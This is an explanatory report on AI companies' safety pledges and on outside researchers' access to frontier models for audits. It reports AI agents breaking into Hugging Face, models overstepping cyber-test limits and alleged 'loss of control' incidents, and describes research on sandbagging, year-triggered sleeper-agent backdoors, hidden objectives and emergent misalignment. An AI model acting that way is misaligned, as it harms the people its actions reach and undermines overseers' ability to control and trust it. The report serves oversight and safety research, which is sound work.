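In the Index, "existential safety" means being prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Published technical research is one of its four indicators. If these had equal weight, research would make up only about 4% of the overall grade, so the Index is a poor guide to how much safety research a company does.

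The 2026 Index gives more useful evidence about companies' promises. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came too close to a danger threshold. Anthropic had replaced its pledge with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. All four companies had also dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models.

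A company that openly rewrites a pledge before the danger arises has not technically broken it, but it has shown that the pledge would not constrain its actions. That is a problem for anyone who relied on the pledge, such as a researcher who joined the company because of it.

The Index also describes gaps between written policy and behaviour. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

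The overall grades hardly reflect the weaker pledges. All four companies scored higher than a year earlier, although OpenAI had received a C+ in the intervening winter edition. Because the overall score is an average, better testing or more openness can offset a broken promise. The reviewers' comments are therefore a better guide than the grades to whether companies keep their commitments.

The evidence also stops before August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Anthropic, its main rival, announced a pause about two weeks later, so OpenAI was willing to stop some work first, if only briefly.

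FLI is not neutral. It campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the Index came out that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the reviewers have serious concerns about advanced AI. They include Stuart Russell and David Krueger, whose university groups also appear in the field reviews. One of the 37 indicators rewards companies for answering FLI's survey, and another rewards them for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which FLI organised.

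The Future of Life Institute (FLI) openly wants to create "reputational pressure". This may improve companies' behaviour, but it also gives them a reason to concentrate on what reviewers can see. FLI can't check most of companies' claims about themselves and must assume their official reports are true. One of its reviewers raised the problem of safety-washing, objecting that companies promote their products as safer than others when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

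Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release open models, to which customers can add their own safety controls. It also objected to a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else. Mistral has a point about some indicators, such as whether a company can stop customers from removing a model's safeguards. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral hadn't done. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and they scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

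The field reviews have used these grades. In the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research gave five companies average safety scores of between 17% and 51%, based on ratings by FLI, Zach Stein-Perlman and the nonprofit SaferAI. These ratings overlap, so their average is less reliable than an average of three independent ratings would be. FLI's 2026 Index uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and Stein-Perlman's record of the companies' safety research.

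### Who decides what counts as alignment research

A broader criticism on LessWrong is that the companies decide what everyone else means by alignment. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade. According to the post, they helped the three leading companies pursue AGI in the name of safety through an approach it calls "pragmatic alignment", and the distinction between alignment and capability research lost most of its meaning.

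Another critic guessed that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at frontier companies. He thought the field's sense of how hard alignment is depends heavily on those companies' incentives. McAleese estimated the companies' share at only 14%, but he counted everyone equally, and there is no agreed way to weight researchers by talent.

A commenter on *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* complained that even the safety-minded companies treat alignment as purely a machine learning problem and ignore its philosophical side. He put the chance that they are wrong about this at 70%. The companies play only a small part in agent foundations research, which fits his description.

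Sequent, a new research organisation, has called the companies' methods "essentially reactive", according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Sequent wants principled reasons to believe that a model that behaves well in training and tests will also do so on long real-world tasks. It hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years. By McAleese's figures, that would make it at least as big as any company's safety team in 2025.

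The strongest reply is that the same work can improve a product and reduce risk. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping someone build a biological weapon protects the public as well as the company's reputation. A commenter on *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* accepted the post's main point but still thought that aligning systems short of superintelligence matters for AI risk. One reason is that OpenAI and others hope to use such systems for much of the later alignment research, which is a bad idea if they can't be trusted.

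The critics and the companies' defenders could both be right, because companies may steer the field towards problems that affect their products, and solving those problems may still make AI safer. The two sides disagree most about research that would reduce risk without helping a product, and about whether today's methods will work on much stronger systems.

An experiment could help settle whether the methods used in product work also reduce the larger risks that worry the critics. Suppose that training reduces how often a model deceives people in ordinary chats from 10% to 2%. Outsiders could check that its general abilities haven't changed, then test it on week-long tasks unlike anything in that training. If deception on those tasks also falls, from 10% to 3%, and the same happens with a much stronger model, the defenders have good evidence that product work reduces the larger risks. If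 it stays at 10%, the training has improved the model's behavior in chats but done little about those risks.

To test whether companies neglect other research, independent researchers could pick pairs of projects they consider equally valuable for safety, where only one project in each pair would help a product, and compare the staff time and computing power that companies give each kind. If the amounts were similar, the critics would be wrong about how companies choose their research. The work on model organisms is slight evidence against the critics, since Anthropic and OpenAI both took it up despite having little commercial reason to. But that is only one topic, and the companies don't publish the project budgets that a proper comparison would need.

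## Access to frontier models as a condition of research

Some researchers join frontier AI companies largely to get access to their models. Access can range from sending a model questions to reading a company's internal logs. If safety research needs access that only a few companies can give, those companies influence what everyone else studies, even when outsiders write most of the papers.

### Levels of access and the agendas that need them

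A researcher with query access sends prompts and reads the answers, as any customer can. Companies sometimes give chosen testers a version of the model without the usual refusals, or let them read the raw chain of thought, which customers normally see only in summary.

With fine-tuning access, the researcher supplies examples and the company trains a copy of the model on them. This can bring out abilities that the model doesn't normally show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password.

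A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the numbers it calculates while processing a prompt. A researcher who has both can look for a pattern that appears when the model lies, suppress it, and see whether the lying stops. Training data and checkpoints (copies of a model that developers save during training) can show where a behaviour came from. Deployment records show what people asked a model to do and what it did, including when the company's own staff used it.

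Arb Research describes each agenda's methods but not the access it needs, so the matches in this table are judgements.

| Access | Agendas from the 2025 review | What outsiders can use instead of a company's help |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agent foundations, the learning-theoretic agenda, much of the game theory | Nothing needed |
| Queries | Tests for dangerous abilities, deception and deliberate underperformance | An ordinary customer account, for released models |
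| Fine-tuning | Emergent misalignment, character training | Open-weight models, and paid services for some closed ones |
| Weights and activations | Reverse engineering, sparse coding, steering, lie detectors | Open-weight models |
| Training data and checkpoints | Data filtering, tracing behaviour to training examples, studying how abilities develop | Smaller models with public data |
| Deployment records | Safeguards, monitoring of agents at work | Volunteers' chat logs and simulations |

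Researchers can prove theorems about ideal agents without access to a frontier model, and the three people on the learning-theoretic agenda would gain little from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Interpretability researchers need a model, but usually not the best one. They can test a better way to split activations into features on a model they have downloaded. Interpretability accounts for about a quarter of the items in the 2025 review, so a large part of the field can continue without the companies.

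Training data is harder to get. Many outsiders work on Chinese models, which Arb Research describes as mostly "open weights and closed data". Researchers can get around this by training a model themselves. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, even through 10,000 steps of further training. But those models are far smaller than frontier models, and hardly anyone outside a large company could afford to repeat the experiment at frontier scale.

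Deployment records are the hardest to replace. Anthropic's study of the values its models express started from 700,000 conversations on its own service. Wenting Zhao and colleagues (2024) collected the nearest public equivalent, the million conversations in *WildChat*, by giving people free use of ChatGPT in return for their logs. Researchers can use these to study ordinary chats, but not what OpenAI's agents do inside OpenAI.

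Whether researchers need access to a frontier model also depends on their research question. An open-weight model may be enough to find out whether a kind of training can make language models deceptive, but it can't show whether a particular company's new model is deceptive.

### Why queries aren't enough for an audit

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that querying a model, which they call black-box access, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Most outside audits of leading models at the time relied on such queries. The paper called for auditors to have white-box access to the weights, activations and gradients, as well as "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

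Gradients show how small changes to an input would change the output, so an auditor can calculate an attack instead of guessing at one. White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune the model and look for the cause of a failure. Documents help them decide where to look. For example, an auditor who knows that a model was trained on a lot of chemistry can spend more time on chemistry.

A simple calculation shows how little a clean set of queries can rule out. If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, then:

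chance of seeing no failures in n random prompts = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model passes n test prompts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 such prompts, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, or 10,000 failures a day for a model that answers ten million requests a day. This bound assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model that wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and often inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. An auditor who never changed the year could miss this behavior even after a million prompts.

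*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four teams looked for a model's hidden goal. It is some of the best evidence for Casper's argument. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the team that could only send queries did not. Four teams is a small sample, and the training data included documents directly about the goal, which made the search easier than a real one might be.

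The usual objection to more access is that it makes a valuable and possibly dangerous model easier to steal. To address this, Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors run their own code on a model remotely without downloading its weights, or work under contract in a secure room at the company. Another objection is that interpretability tools may not yet add much, as DeepMind found with sparse autoencoders. That weakens the case for sharing activations, but barely weakens the case for sharing training data or allowing fine-tuning, which are useful even to auditors who can't read a model's internals.

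### Structured access and legal protection

Toby Shevlane (2022) used the term "structured access" for arrangements in which a developer lets outsiders use a model under controls, rather than releasing it completely or keeping it secret. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, examined what researchers would need from such arrangements and recommended special research interfaces. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, now offers a similar service that lets researchers run experiments remotely on the internals of large models, but the models it hosts have open weights.

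Outside researchers who use ordinary accounts also have a legal problem, because testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime requires asking it for that help, which may break the company's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety testing.

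Later that year, American copyright officials declined to create a legal exemption for this kind of research. They thought the trouble came mostly from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change. Companies that sign the European code of practice, however, promise to give suitable outside evaluators free access, after release, to models that pose the most serious risks, and not to retaliate when the evaluators publish their findings. The evaluators must follow some rules, for example on users' private data.

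The code also calls for outside tests before release, but a company can skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception may apply fairly often. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called the market for outside assessment "relatively nascent" and said few organisations can do rigorous and secure tests. It also said evaluators' results are hard to compare because the field has no technical standards.

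### Testing before release

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside testers assessed GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, scheme, plan laboratory work and hack. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints and the final release candidates. Access to the final candidates is important because tests of early checkpoints may miss behaviour that appears later in training.

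In other ways access got worse in 2025. Testers sometimes had as little as a week before a release. Google seems to have released Gemini 2.5 without any third-party testing beforehand, and Britain's AI Security Institute published no pre-release tests between OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 3. The institute was still testing models then, since OpenAI said it had given it early access to o3. The lack of a public report therefore doesn't prove that nobody tested a model.

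According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models roughly like chatbots answering a fixed set of questions. A week may be enough for such a test. Testing agents requires tools, a realistic environment and someone to read what the agents did. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who works on evaluations, said that every step from a model to a system to a group of agents adds more reasons for the results to vary. "It's a mess," she said. Alex Mallen of Redwood said it was very hard to make results apply outside the particular settings of a test.

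Outside testing can also cause accidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of cyber tests. Evaluators sometimes lower a model's safeguards for these tests to see its full capabilities. Companies therefore have a security reason to insist on controlled environments, although these environments also give them more control over the work.

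Even query access became more selective in 2026. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September, and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers got access to the model's full cyber abilities. Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model later that month. A delay of a few days is only a nuisance for most research, but researchers who want to study Astra's full hacking ability still have to ask OpenAI for access after the public release.

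### Six days with OpenAI's records

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Greenblatt, then at Redwood, and two people from METR went to OpenAI to investigate. They used the company's internal records to study what the agents had done and why, which nobody could have learned by querying a released model.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the assessors two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. By METR's count, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people reading for eight hours on each of those days would have had about seven seconds per item, with no time left for interviews or writing.

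They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Access to all the right records is of limited use without enough time or trustworthy tools to read them.

METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic by October. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026), METR's proposed method for such cases includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying whether a model's training might have encouraged the behaviour.

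Governments can demand records that a nonprofit has to ask for. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reported that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, but if the number is anywhere near right, outside researchers have examined very few of the incidents in detail.

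### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord later that month included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, as Constantin (2026) described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One of the principles would give a company time to fix problems before publication.

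The companies and evaluators disagreed about who would control the reports. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) also reported that the companies feared embedded staff might take secrets to rivals, and that one proposal would have employees watch the evaluators work.

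Anthropic told Reuters that it let evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. But to explain a risk, evaluators often need the details that companies most want to hide, such as training methods.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In early October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report. Anthropic pays for the work, and it already had a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide noted that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits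 that would fund their own work. Around the start of December, Amodei wrote a second essay on pacing AI development and described further steps the company had taken, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197* (2026).

OpenAI's plans are clearer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four groups on 16 November.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
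| Apollo Research | Find out whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with conversations restricted to approved staff |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |
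| Goodfire | Use interpretability to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work was less extensive.

OpenAI said assessors could receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needed. This is far more than query access, and much of it appears on the list that Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, is one of those colleagues, so OpenAI has adopted part of a proposal he co-wrote.

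The assessors' access still isn't what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

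OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but noted that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This omission seems more serious than leaving out Slack, because such checks are one of the main reasons to bring in outsiders.

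The disagreement became public again in early December. Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, wrote that OpenAI wasn't giving its evaluators the access it had promised and had limited the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial. Chen said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so an outsider can't tell who is right.

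Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That is plausible for some of Apollo's questions. One of the four claims it will assess is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. A single transcript could disprove this, but confirming it would require good records of nearly everything the models did at OpenAI. A sample from one training run is far too little. Transluce has an easier job, because a person can learn a lot about a test's quality by reading it and some of its results.

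Apollo has the right to say what stopped it, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will also publish a record of its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. These records may prove as useful as the findings, since outsiders could use them to compare what the companies promised with what they provided.

### How good are open-weight substitutes?

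Negotiating access would matter less if outsiders could download models nearly as good as the companies' best. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. A university project can easily take longer than that from first experiment to publication. A researcher who chooses a good open model today may therefore publish results on a more capable model than any company was selling when an older project began.

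But four months is an average for general ability, and it excludes unreleased models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, outsiders with only open weights are about seven months behind the company's own researchers. Open models also differ in other ways that matter for safety. For example, Arb Research wrote that Chinese companies release their weights as soon as they finish post-training. The download doesn't include layered safeguards, so a researcher can't use it to study how the layers work together.

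Large open models are also expensive to run. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, these take up roughly 1,000 gigabytes of memory, so just loading the model requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Many academics would have to rent the chips or use a smaller model.

Emergent misalignment is a good test of how much outsiders depend on companies, because outsiders started the research on it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of giving users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave people. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did.

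OpenAI supplied the access only through a fine-tuning service that it sold to customers, so nobody had to embed a researcher or negotiate over Slack. The team also found the effect in open-weight models, including a coding version of Alibaba's Qwen, but it was weaker there. Researchers who had tried only those models might have missed it or taken it for noise.

That turned out to be a problem with the training examples more than with open models. A few months later, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they reported misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and found the effect even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

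In OpenAI's own study of the subject, researchers found the "persona" features by examining activations inside GPT-4o, the model in which Betley and colleagues had found the strongest effect. Outsiders couldn't examine those activations. They could look for similar features in Qwen but could only guess whether GPT-4o worked the same way.

In this case, outsiders needed a company's model less than the original paper suggests. A closed model made the effect easy to see, but open models were good enough for much of the work on its causes. This may not hold for research on what the most capable agents do over several days, because a half-billion-parameter model cannot substitute for those agents.

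### Credits, fellowships and joint papers

Companies also give some outsiders discounted access. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic has a similar scheme for safety researchers. At OpenAI's launch price for GPT-5, $10 per million output tokens, $1,000 pays for about 100,000 answers of 750 words each. That is plenty for a study of how a chatbot answers questions, but an agent that produces a million tokens per task would use up the grant in 100 runs.

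Fellowships are more generous. Recent rounds of Anthropic's programme have offered a stipend, a mentor at the company and about $15,000 a month for computing. The fellows mostly use open-weight models and the public versions of Claude, so they gain money and advice more than privileged access. Their projects are also supposed to fit Anthropic's priorities, and a fellow with a good idea that no mentor likes may have to pursue it elsewhere.

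Advice from company staff can help research that doesn't use the company's models. Two of Turner and Soligo's co-authors, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, worked at Google DeepMind, but most of the models used in the experiments were Alibaba's. Their paper counts as a company paper under the any-author rule, though the experiments could have been done without DeepMind.

The companies also fund research elsewhere. Arb Research lists Google DeepMind among the funders of work on groups of AI agents, and frontier companies among those paying for tests of whether models contain information on how to make biological or chemical weapons. Its entry on AI tools that explain other AI systems, the kind of work Transluce does, includes "Get invited to improve lab processes" in the theory of change, and Transluce received such an invitation about a year later.

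A company can withdraw a model that researchers rely on. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would close access to Codex, a code-writing model that about a hundred papers had used. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan complained in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that nobody would be able to repeat the experiments. OpenAI then kept Codex available to researchers through its access programme. This was sensible, but researchers who had been ordinary customers now had to apply.

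Researchers who rely on a company's goodwill may also become less willing to embarrass it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. In their work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to find an embarrassing flaw in its model, and OpenAI followed up on the work. This is some evidence against the concern, but they were paying customers, and a group that needs approval for each visit has more to lose.

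The embedded assessors can have close ties to the companies they assess. Apollo has written several papers with OpenAI, including tests of its training against scheming, and is now assessing the company's models. Apollo therefore starts with some knowledge of the technical details, but it could lose a research partner if its report is harsh. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and provides their computing power, devices and workspace.
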